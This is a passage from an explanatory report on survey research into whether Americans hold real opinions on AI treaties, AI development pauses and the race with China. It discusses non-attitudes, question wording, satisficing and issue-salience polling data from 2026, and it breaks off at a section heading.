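# Low salience and non-attitudes in public opinion on AI foreign policy

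## What is a non-attitude, and what do polls on AI treaties and races ask?

A non-attitude is an answer to a survey question from someone who had no opinion on the matter before being asked. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how common such answers are. The argument matters again now that pollsters ask the public whether countries should sign treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), whether AI development should slow down, and whether the United States must stay ahead of China. Most of this polling is American. The results often appear to show strong support for restraint, meaning slowing, pausing or limiting AI development, by one country alone or by agreement between countries. How reliable that support is depends on how many respondents already held the opinions they gave.

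The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked one such question in May and June 2026, when it surveyed 19,564 adults in politically competitive states and congressional districts. The questionnaire for *Common Ground in the Battleground?* lists proposals, including "The US actively working with other nations to create an international treaty", followed by the purpose, "to regulate large-scale AI programs." Respondents could pick only "Favor" or "Oppose". Between 70% and 84% picked "Favor", depending on the state or district. In a national survey that February, 77% did, according to the program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

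Some of those people had surely thought about AI treaties before. Others first read about the idea in the poll question. They may have answered "Favor" because they dislike unregulated technology, like the sound of countries working together, or had just approved five domestic AI rules in a row and saw no reason to oppose the sixth proposal. The question left out which countries would join, what the treaty would forbid and how anyone would check compliance. Respondents could not have looked up these details, since nobody had drafted such a treaty.

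A figure of 77% support doesn't show how many respondents had an opinion before they were asked. Suppose 40% had none. If they picked at random, half of them favoured the treaty, and 95% of the people with real opinions must have favoured it too (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77). If instead 90% of them chose "Favor" because the proposal sounded pleasant, support among people with real opinions was only about 68%. When 77% of a sample says yes, at most 46% can be answering at random, but any share could be inventing an answer if they favour the treaty as often as everyone else.

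### The basic terms

An attitude is a lasting evaluation that a person already holds when the interview begins. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI is job losses, including his own. That worry is an attitude, but a person can hold it firmly and still have no view on an AI treaty. If asked about the treaty, that person would be giving a non-attitude, because they had no view before the question, even if they answered honestly and carefully worked out a sensible response on the spot.

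Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much weight people give it when they judge politics. Jobs are plainly salient to that driver. The poll Ortutay and Sanders reported on, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, is weaker evidence of salience. About eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, but the pollster had named that goal for them.

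A topline is the percentage of the whole sample giving each answer. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. In the topline, 12% chose the United States, 36% China, 18% "about equally advanced" and 33% "Not sure".

That last answer was a no-opinion option, meaning a "not sure" or "don't know" that the question openly offers. The Pew Research Center (2026) offered no such option on the very next question, about how important it is for the US to lead the world in AI. Online respondents could only leave the question blank, and phone interviewers recorded a "don't know" without reading it out as a choice. Almost everybody gave a rating. A third of Americans said they were unsure who is ahead, but this doesn't show that they are more certain about the goal, because only the first question made it easy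 to say they were unsure. Researchers disagree about whether pollsters should offer the option at all. According to Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality*, many experienced researchers expect it to take pressure off people who have no opinion, while others suspect that it gives people who do have one an excuse not to think.

In a split-ballot experiment, random groups receive different versions of the same question. The Pew Research Center (2026) set up its February 2026 AI survey to allow this by randomly assigning each respondent to Form 1 or Form 2. A pollster could use two such forms to ask half the sample about "a treaty" and the other half about "a treaty with China". Because respondents are assigned at random, any difference in the answers larger than chance would come from the words "with China".

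A panel is a group of people interviewed more than once, and a panel study compares each person's answers over time. The *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* is the last of six questionnaires that researchers gave the same people about how they see and use AI. The researchers paid a bonus to those who finished the series. The Center for Communication and Civic Renewal (2026), at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has followed a broader American panel since October 2024 and included AI among its topics in spring 2026. Pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. A survey that draws its sample from such a pool is a panel study only if the same people get the same question again.

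A repeated cross-section, such as the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts the same question to a new sample each time. In September 2026, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That stability could equally mean that nobody changed their mind or that many people switched in both directions and cancelled each other out.

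### Four kinds of question

Pollsters' questions about AI and foreign policy can be sorted into facts, goals, policies and trade-offs.

Pew's question about who is ahead concerns a fact, so evidence is relevant, a respondent can be wrong, and "Not sure" is often the sensible reply. Pew also asked how important it is for the US to lead, which is a question about a goal. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that around four in ten Americans call US leadership extremely or very important, and 22% call it not too important or not at all important. Respondents can rate one goal highly without rating another lower.

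Policy questions ask about something a government might do, such as signing a treaty or ordering a pause, and the details matter. Three quite different agreements each drew 77% support. The first is the one-sentence treaty proposal of 2026. The second, described in the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence*, is a treaty with an international agency that would inspect countries' AI projects. Respondents in that February 2024 survey first read a briefing and arguments for and against the treaty. The third comes from ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It asked about an agreement in which President Trump would sit down with China and "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence", keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and terrorists; 77% supported it and 14%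 were not sure. A treaty that binds everyone is a different policy from a deal that America dictates, so equal support does not show that respondents had the same thing in mind.

Support for a policy also depends on which alternative the pollster offers. The AI Policy Institute, which studies and polls on advanced AI, tested a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of likely US voters. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. These results are consistent, since a voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would answer this way. But a campaigner could quote either 63% or 21% as "support for a ban".

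A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goals, such as safety and a lead over China. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 9% preferred speed even if that meant fewer rules. The question can also name a more serious drawback. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which slowing down could mean falling behind other countries, and respondents split.

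A person's opinion on one kind of question need not carry over to another, because the connection depends on what else she believes and wants. Someone who believes that China is ahead will probably oppose a pause if she also wants America to lead and thinks that rules hold American companies back. If she fears the technology more than she fears China, the same belief gives her a reason to want a treaty, which would restrain the country in front. If she has never considered what a treaty could achieve, her belief about who is ahead does not lead her to favor any policy.

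There is good evidence that these connections are loose. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, analysed a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organisation RAND. On ten-point scales, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Although the two questions seem similar, the correlation between the answers was only 0.56, so either one accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other.

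The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among people who did choose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, despite the high ratings for American leadership. Sargent and colleagues read "None of the above" as a sign that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences about such institutions. That is plausible, although people who have thought about the question and distrust every option might also choose that answer. The statistical model gives some support to the researchers' reading, because people who attached more importance to American leadership were more likely to choose any of the named arrangements, including multinational partnerships, over "None of the above". Caring about the race therefore seems to be linked more to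 having a preference at all than to having a nationalist one.

### Why these questions are unusually hard

A question about an AI treaty combines an unfamiliar technology, a foreign rival and a policy instrument that few people have encountered, and each is difficult on its own. "Large-scale AI programs" may suggest a chatbot to one respondent and a weapons system to another, and the technology keeps changing. Many people know little about the rival's position, as the 33% who answered "Not sure" in Pew's polling suggest. To judge the instrument, a respondent would need some idea of what inspectors could look for in a data centre and whether a government could hide it from them.

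To judge the treaty on its merits, a person needs a view on how dangerous the technology is, whether China would keep its word, and whether anyone would find out if it did not. The Maryland questionnaire also asked about a more familiar subject, a rule that publicly distributed deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must carry a label. Many people have seen a deepfake, and everyone has seen a label. The labelling rule drew 86% support nationally and the treaty 77%, a gap too small to show that people found the treaty much harder to judge. But the only options were "Favor" and "Oppose", so respondents had little chance to show that they found a question difficult. The AI Policy Institute's survey allowed "not sure". In it, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 6% disagreed. Coordinating AI standards with allies, a milder step than a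 treaty with a rival, drew 55% support and 26% opposition, which leaves about a fifth of voters without a position.

### How much polling exists, and who uses it

There are many polls about AI in general. The largest catalogue of them is AI SHARE, the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange, which a laboratory at Purdue University developed with collaborators at three other American universities. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) counted about 1,800 survey questions in it, from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The questions cover work, medicine, policing and many other subjects, so the total does not show how much polling there is on foreign policy. The studies counted also predate the recent surveys on treaties and on the race with China.

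Pollsters asked many of these questions only once. Dreksler and her co-authors list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. One exception is a regular YouGov survey, used in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), in which the share of American workers worried about the automation of their own type of work rose from 23% in 2021 to 31% in early 2025. A separate collection, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, holds 1,785 questions, three of them in its group on concern about human extinction from AI. A reader who wants to know whether opinion on a given AI policy has changed will usually find several different questions instead of one repeated question, which would be far more useful.

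The polls are still influential. Advocacy groups collect them as proof of public backing, as in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), and the AI Policy Institute put the word "majority" in the title of its report. When the White House published an AI plan that opposed regulation, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasted the plan with poll results. The British government publishes its own surveys. Journalists also base forecasts on headline results. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* interpreted the battleground survey as a sign that lawmakers would face growing pressure to support AI legislation.

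The same survey data can be used to support either an AI treaty or an AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* draws on the same survey that showed high trust in multinational partnerships, yet it reports "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans share their government's view of AI as a contest the country must win. If many of the survey answers are non-attitudes, a government that relied on them to negotiate a treaty or race ahead could lose public support once opponents began to argue. Dismissing all the answers as made up would be just as careless, because people may hold firm views about safety or China without knowing anything about treaties.

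No single measurement separates opinions from non-attitudes, so researchers use several tests:

- People seldom hold firm views on things they never think about, so researchers look at how often AI comes up when nobody has prompted it.
- The don't-know rate, the share of respondents who say "don't know", "not sure" or "no opinion", gives a rough count of people without a view, provided that the question lets them say so.
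- A settled opinion should survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning of the question alone.
- A person with an opinion should give much the same answer some months later, unless events or arguments have changed it.
- Answers about AI policy should fit a person's broader beliefs, for example about China, technology or regulation.
- Someone who holds a considered view should usually keep it after hearing a good argument on the other side.

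## How do people answer questions they have not thought about?

The simplest test of whether people will give opinions they did not already hold is to ask them about something that does not exist. In 1947 Sam Gill, an American market researcher, asked people about an imaginary law called the Metallic Metals Act. They could call it a good move for the United States, a good thing but a matter for the individual states, all right for foreign countries but unnecessary at home, or of no value at all. Gill wrote in the magazine *Tide* that 70% claimed to have an opinion.

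The figure is poor evidence, although it became a classic. Gill's article left out how many people he interviewed, who they were and how hard the interviewers pressed for an answer. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many of the best-known experiments on question wording, later looked for documentation of the survey, found none and concluded that it was an anecdote. The question probably raised the number, because all four statements imply that the act is real.

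Better documented experiments produced lower figures. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a Public Affairs Act that they had invented. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* gives their wording: "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed." *Nonattitudes*, a review of the early research by Smith (1981), reports that 33% of a Cincinnati-area sample agreed or disagreed. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real bills that hardly anyone could have heard of, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, and between 26% and 31% offered an opinion. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that in both research programmes the share fell to around one in ten when the interviewer first gave people a chance to say they had no opinion.

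Sturgis and Smith ran their own version in Britain in 2006, using a five-point scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Only 15% took a side on a fictitious Monetary Control Bill and 11% on an Agricultural Trade Bill. Between a fifth and a quarter chose "neither support nor oppose", which let them answer without taking a stand or admitting they had never heard of the bill. When HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the Public Affairs Act question online with an "unsure" option, 85% chose it.

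The share of people who invent an opinion depends heavily on how easy it is to decline. In a split-ballot experiment with three made-up issues, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986, *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*) also found that people answer largely because of pressure from the way interviewers ask the question and handle a "don't know". The Maryland question on an AI treaty applied a good deal of that pressure, since it allowed only "Favor" or "Oppose". But it would be wrong to subtract the 33% in Cincinnati from the 77% who favoured the treaty, because the Public Affairs Act question gave respondents little more than a name, whereas the treaty question explained what the treaty was for. The explanation made the question easier to answer without an earlier opinion, but also easier to answer sensibly.

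### Guesses with reasons behind them

Fictitious-issue experiments suggest that people often answer questions they have not thought about by guessing what the issue is. The political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers changed from one interview to the next, supposed that people without opinions choose almost at random. Smith distinguishes people who confuse an imaginary law with a real one, people who work out from its name what it probably does, and people who pick an answer blindly to hide their ignorance. He thinks that confusion with a real law is rare and that working out a meaning is common. Many respondents asked about the Monetary Control Act seem to have reasoned that they supported programmes to curb inflation, that this act was one, and that they therefore supported it. The reasoning was logical, but the act actually dealt with bank regulation.

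Respondents also use political cues. In 1995 the *Washington Post* told respondents that President Clinton had called for repeal of the Public Affairs Act. According to Brookings, 43% of them expressed an opinion, with Democrats agreeing with Clinton and Republicans disagreeing. In the British study, Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill. Sturgis and Smith suspect that people thought the bill was about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were in the news at the time.

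Informed people sometimes invent opinions too. In *Educated Don't Knows*, Smith reports that less educated Americans gave more opinions on the obscure and fictitious laws, but the difference disappeared when the question offered a no-opinion option. In Britain, education made no difference. People who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to invent an opinion, but people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to. On the trade bill, the effect of interest was larger when the interviewer asked about interest first, perhaps because it is awkward to claim an interest in politics and then admit ignorance. A poll that opens by asking how closely people follow AI news might encourage invented answers in the same way.

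People can reason about an AI treaty in the same way as about the Monetary Control Act. A respondent who wants governments to control dangerous technology may favour a treaty that is meant to help them do so. She learns the treaty's purpose from the question, so she is unlikely to be badly wrong about it. Her answer is still a non-attitude, and although it is some evidence that she wants control, it doesn't show whether she thinks the treaty would work.

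### Settling for a good-enough answer

Working out what an unfamiliar law might do takes more effort than many respondents make. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes four steps in answering a question well. The respondent interprets the question, searches her memory for anything relevant, combines what she finds into a judgement, and matches the judgement to one of the available answers. A long questionnaire requires repeating these steps many times. People who lack the energy or interest "satisfice", a term Krosnick borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon, meaning that they settle for an answer that is good enough. In the weak form they carry out every step carelessly, and in the strong form they skip the memory search and the judgement and choose whatever answer looks easy to defend.

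Respondents who want to finish quickly often choose the first acceptable answer. This favours options near the top of the list when the survey is on paper or on a screen. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the last ones usually gain instead because they are freshest in memory.

The same shortcut produces agreement with almost any statement, a tendency called acquiescence. People usually begin by looking for reasons a statement might be true. If they tire before they reach the reasons against it, they agree. Others agree out of politeness, without considering the statement. In ten studies that Krosnick reviewed, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite, although the two figures should be about equal. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both.

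Krosnick puts the average effect at about ten percentage points. Subtracting ten points from the 86% agreement on an off switch in the AI Policy Institute's survey would still leave a very large majority, but a 55% majority would fall below half. That figure is an average across many subjects, so the right correction for an AI question could be larger or smaller.

Satisficing also explains the appeal of middle options. Respondents who choose the neutral point on a scale don't have to weigh the two sides or defend a position. Endorsing the status quo or saying "don't know" can serve the same purpose. Low effort can therefore raise or lower measured support for an AI policy. If a poll asks people to agree or disagree that AI development should slow down, hurried respondents will tend to agree. If it offers a five-point scale, some of them will move to the middle and support will look weaker.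 When asked to rate several goals in a row, they may call every one "very important".

There is good evidence that effort matters. Acquiescence is more common among tired respondents, among people with weaker cognitive skills and on difficult questions. But Krosnick reports that people who consider an issue unimportant, or who feel less strongly or less certain about it, acquiesce no more than anyone else, even though they should be the least motivated respondents. The theory therefore explains tired or struggling respondents better than it explains people who have not given AI much thought.

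### Answering from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offered a model that applies to careful respondents as well. They argued that most people do not hold ready-made opinions as specific as the questions in polls. What people do hold is a collection of considerations, a consideration being any reason, fact or feeling that could incline them towards one answer. The model makes three assumptions:

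1. Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. People answer a question by averaging across the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
3. Chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, but those a person has thought about recently have an advantage.

Suppose a woman has five considerations about an AI treaty. Three favour it: AI seems dangerous, companies will not restrain themselves, and countries have signed arms treaties before. Two count against it: America might lose its lead, and international agencies are slow. If she answers quickly, only one of the five may come to mind. If each is equally likely to be that one, she has a 60% chance of saying "favour".

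Suppose a pollster interviews her again months later, and she again draws one consideration at random. She gives the same answer twice if she says "favour" both times (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or "oppose" both times (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Her two answers therefore match 52% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses would. Yet in a sample of 1,000 people like her, about 600 (60%) would favour the treaty in each interview, even though about 480 would change their answer from one interview to the next.

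A preface to the question can change her likely answer without changing any of her existing beliefs. If the pollster first mentions that China has broken agreements and could hide a data centre from inspectors, she has two more considerations against the treaty. Only three of her seven considerations now favour it, so the chance that she answers "favour" drops to 43%. The drop is larger under the third assumption. If the two new considerations are each twice as likely to come to mind as each of the older ones, the chance falls to 3 in 9, or 33%.

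Thinking harder makes her answers more consistent. If she recalls three of her original five considerations and goes with the majority, she favours the treaty 70% of the time, and her answers in two interviews match 58% of the time. If she recalls all five, she always favours it. After the preface she has seven considerations, and if she weighs them all, she always opposes it. Careful thought keeps chance and reminders of things she has already considered from changing her answer, but new reasons can still change it, as they should.

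A well-known Cold War experiment shows how strongly an earlier question can affect what people take into account. Pollsters asked a random half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37% said it should. The other half first answered whether Russia should admit American reporters, and most said it should. In that group, 73% were then willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. Presumably the earlier question made people think about fairness between the two countries.

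Zaller and Feldman also drew more direct evidence from interviews in which people described their thoughts. The National Election Studies, a long-running American academic survey, interviewed 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. It asked about government job guarantees, aid to black Americans and the level of government services. Some respondents, chosen at random, answered each question normally and then said what had gone through their minds. The others had to discuss the main ideas in the question before answering.

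Conflicting thoughts were common. Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% of people who explained their answers afterwards showed some ambivalence over the two interviews, for example by giving reasons on both sides. Among those who had to stop and think before answering, about 75% did. In May, one teacher emphatically favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. Neither answer was a random guess, and the teacher may not have noticed the contradiction.

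People's thoughts also tended to match their answers. Among those who explained themselves afterwards, the correlation between the direction of their remarks and their answers averaged 0.70. That figure may be too high, since people may invent reasons to justify an answer they have just given. Among those who spoke before answering, and so had no answer to justify, the correlation averaged about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in recording the answers. They also concede that a correlation cannot prove that the thoughts caused the answers. Someone who already held an opinion might recall it first and then think of reasons that fit. The study therefore gives strong evidence that people have mixed feelings about political issues, and weaker evidence that they form their answers on the spot.

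American politicians had also argued about those three issues for decades. People have heard much less argument about AI treaties, so a typical respondent may have only one or two considerations to draw on. If these favour control, she will say "favour" every time a pollster asks, and will seem to hold a settled opinion until someone gives her a reason to doubt it.

### Opinions that people cannot put into words

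Zaller's 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, extended the sampling model by explaining where considerations come from. In this model, people receive messages from political leaders, accept those that suit their existing loyalties, and later sample from what they have accepted. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still considers the model sound but thinks the book understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to articulate to a pollster.

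Political scientists use the term "latent opinion" for opinion that may not show up in polls but is likely to emerge later and to matter when it does. Zaller gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out of office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no such deep commitment, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right.

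Zaller also identifies the opposite problem, in which people adopt their party leaders' positions and repeat them in surveys but often give them little weight when they vote. He calls these opinions possibly "more than non-attitudes, but less than real demands". A fluent answer about beating China could be one of them. A person who gives a muddled answer about AI treaties, on the other hand, might be furious if an AI system caused a disaster. Latent opinion like this is hard to test in advance, so an analyst can attribute almost any hidden feeling to the public. Kennedy's belief was a politician's guess about an event that had not happened.

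### Answers as messages

All these accounts assume that respondents are trying to report what they think, even if they do it badly. In the working paper *How We Do Things with Surveys*, Neblo, Minozzi and Green argue that people also use their answers to do other things, such as show loyalty to a party, present themselves as good citizens or annoy a researcher they consider biased. They draw on the philosophy of speech acts, which began with J. L. Austin's observation that people use words to promise, greet and insult as well as to describe. Austin distinguished between the words or marks, what the speaker means to do with them, and their effect on the world. A survey respondent, for example, ticks a box, may mean it as a show of support for her side, and slightly raises a published percentage.

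Their clearest example comes from the 2020 American election. After Republican leaders had criticised postal voting, some Republicans who had voted by mail, according to official records, told pollsters that they had voted in person. Neblo and his co-authors think these voters were describing what people like them ought to have done. They interpret the answers about obscure laws similarly, as a way for respondents to express an attitude to the broader issue they thought the law was about.

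This correction is useful but easy to take too far. The paper treats false claims of having voted as self-presentation and says that the people who make them are neither confused nor forgetful. Krosnick describes evidence to the contrary. False claims become more common as time passes after an election, and one group of researchers reduced them considerably by warning respondents that memory can be unreliable, so at least some of these people had probably misremembered. Researchers can check claims of voting against official records, but no record exists of what a person really thinks about an AI treaty, which makes it much harder to tell whether an answer is a message or a report. Neblo and colleagues themselves accept that reporting is almost certainly the most important thing respondents do.

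### What each account predicts for AI questions

If satisficing is the main problem, the format of a question should matter more than its subject. Some people would agree in one part of a questionnaire that the United States should slow AI development and in another part that it should speed it up. Support for a treaty would fall if the pollster replaced "agree or disagree" with a choice between two opposing statements, and it would fall most late in a long survey.

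If people sample from mixed considerations, their answers should depend on what the pollster has just brought to mind. Asking first about AI accidents would raise support for a treaty, and asking first about Chinese cheating would lower it, even among attentive respondents. Many people would change their answers between interviews while the overall result hardly moved. Answers would be steady only on issues where nearly everything a person has heard points the same way. Even then, an opposing argument could have a large effect because it would be new.

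The speech-act account implies that support for a treaty should depend less on its details than on what supporting it seems to express. People who want to say that someone should take charge of AI would favour a strict treaty and a vague one about equally. That would fit the 77% support for three quite different agreements, although those polls used different samples and questions. Naming a politician should affect support a great deal, as naming Clinton did for a law that did not exist. Attributing a proposed agreement with China to President Trump should therefore raise Republican support and lower Democratic support.

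Latent opinion would show mainly in how voters treated a government after a serious AI accident, or after China had clearly overtaken the United States. Current survey answers about treaties could badly underestimate either reaction.

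## How much do people think about AI as a foreign-policy issue?

People are more likely to make up an answer about an AI treaty if they rarely think about AI, or if they think about it but never connect it with other countries. Researchers mainly measure how much people think about an issue by asking them to name issues unprompted, choose from a list, or say how important a single issue is. These methods can give very different figures for the same issue.

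### Three measures of salience

Healthcare illustrates this. In April 2026, 3% of Americans named it when Gallup (2026) asked an open question about the country's most important problem. In July, the news site Puck showed likely voters a list of 16 issues. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports that 5% chose healthcare as the biggest issue, and 13% put it first or second. When Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research, let people choose three issues from a list, 34% included healthcare. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) reports that in April, the same month as the Gallup poll, 73% called the affordability of healthcare a very big problem when they rated it by itself.

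Separate ratings give the highest figures partly because anyone who considers healthcare the country's biggest problem should also call it a very big problem, while many people who call it a very big problem would put inflation first. If each person chooses one issue from a list of 16, the average issue gets about 6%, whereas everybody could rate all 16 as very important. An issue is even less likely to be named in answer to an open question, because people have to think of it without a prompt. Satisficing can also push the separate ratings up.

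A low figure on the open question therefore doesn't prove that people lack opinions. Gallup's 3%, for example, doesn't mean that the other 97% of Americans have no view on medical bills. But most Americans have paid a medical bill, whereas they come across AI treaties only in the news or in a poll. Low salience is a better reason to suspect non-attitudes when people have no experience of the subject.

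### What people name without prompting

Gallup's open question is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Its interviewers telephone a new national sample each month (1,200 adults in July 2026) and record more than one problem if a person names several. AI has no category of its own. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which could also include complaints about smartphones or social media. The trend that Gallup publishes shows how rarely people mentioned that category or China in 2026, compared with two more prominent problems:

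| Problem named | Feb | Apr | Jun | Jul | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 20% | 11% | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | under 0.5% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Computers and technology | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% |
| Situation with China | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | none |

Computers and technology also drew 1% in August and October, and under 0.5% in May. China again drew no recorded mentions in October. In July, about three people out of 1,200 mentioned technology and about three mentioned China.

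The question can detect sudden changes in what people worry about. From February, mentions of war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing to 8% in April, and mentions of immigration fell from 20% to 8% in May. Mentions of AI showed no similar change. Their increase from under 0.5% in July to 1% in August may mean very little, since in a sample of 1,200 the rounded figure changes when a sixth person mentions AI.

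Some worries about AI are probably counted under other categories. Someone who expects a machine to take her job might say "jobs", and someone who fears AI weapons might say "national security". But in July, mentions of jobs, national security, China and technology together came to only about 2% of the sample, and most of them probably had nothing to do with AI.

### What people choose from a list

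Including AI in a list of issues does little to raise the share of people who choose it, though a list should help an issue that people care about but forget to mention. In May 2026, 1% of likely voters in competitive congressional districts chose AI as the issue that Congress should make a top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026). In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% called AI the country's biggest issue and another 3% called it the second biggest. A month later, 2% put it first and 2% second. The change from 1% to 2% is well within the survey's margin of error.

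Voters who saw "Artificial intelligence" on the screen still chose the cost of living (29% in both months), political corruption or the state of democracy, so forgetfulness can't be the main reason for AI's low score. The few who chose AI may have been thinking of jobs or their children's schooling, and the answers don't show how many were thinking of China.

Foreign policy often ranks low on such lists. The United States was in conflict with Iran at the time of Navigator's survey, yet only 2% of voters chose it as the top priority. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that in a later Gallup survey, the Iran war was one of voters' three leading priorities in October, along with the economy and healthcare. An international issue can matter to many voters even though few put it first, but this one was a war, and AI rivalry has produced nothing that voters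 would notice as easily.

Surveys of voters in the November 2026 congressional elections produced two results that seem to conflict. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News, so its sampling error is tiny. Only about three in ten voters were left for all other issues combined. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

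Both results can be right, because a voter can weigh several major factors but have only one top issue. CBS notes that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Similarly, Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that clear majorities of both parties' voters considered the future of democracy very important to their vote, although far fewer chose democracy as the top issue in the AP poll.

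The same distinction may explain why few congressional staff expected AI to be a major election issue. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior staff published in the spring, 93% expected inflation to be among voters' three most important issues, and 6% expected AI or data centres to be. They may well have been right about what voters would rank highest, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude that voters would ignore data centres.

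### Did attention rise in autumn 2026?

In September 2026, resignations and warnings from people at AI companies put the dangers of AI in the news, but responses to Gallup's open question did not show AI becoming a leading national concern. The share of respondents naming computers and technology was 1% in August, before most of the coverage, and remained 1% in September and October.

That rules out a large jump like the one for the Middle East, but not a small one. In a sample of 1,200, Gallup would report 1% whether six people or seventeen gave the answer, so the number naming technology could have nearly tripled, or fallen, without changing the reported figure. Quinnipiac's September poll also gives no sign of a sudden shift, because expectations of harm from AI had changed little since March.

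Concern about AI was growing, but much of the growth came before the warnings or had other causes. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Gallup published that result in mid-September, so the autumn's news had little time to affect it. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase.

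Opposition to data centres seems to have grown fastest. In February and March, 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area, 21% supported it and 30% were neutral, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* puts opposition at 61% by the summer. Just before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Different pollsters and wordings may explain part of that rise. The neutral option in the Annenberg survey would also lower its opposition figure.

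The reasons people gave were mostly local. PBS News describes critics who complained about noise, falling property values, water use and higher utility bills. Americans could have all of these complaints without considering whether another country's AI was ahead of their country's.

Occasionally, people connected AI with foreign policy. Ramakrishnan and Sanders interviewed a Virginia Republican who had driven past a long row of data centres. He thought their computing power could help the United States stay competitive with other nations, but he worried about how much electricity they used. He works in higher education policy, so he may be more used to thinking about national competition than most people.

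Americans have expectations about AI and China when a pollster asks. Only 5% in the Annenberg survey thought that AI would have a positive effect on US-China relations, the lowest share for any of the seven subjects on its list. In the same survey, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but hearing about a technology is a much weaker test of salience than worrying about it unprompted. China was absent from Gallup's September and October results, which suggests that people seldom think of this gloomy expectation unless asked. Public attention appears to have stayed on jobs, electricity and local building projects, with little sign that it reached treaties or the race between countries.

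### How large is the issue public?

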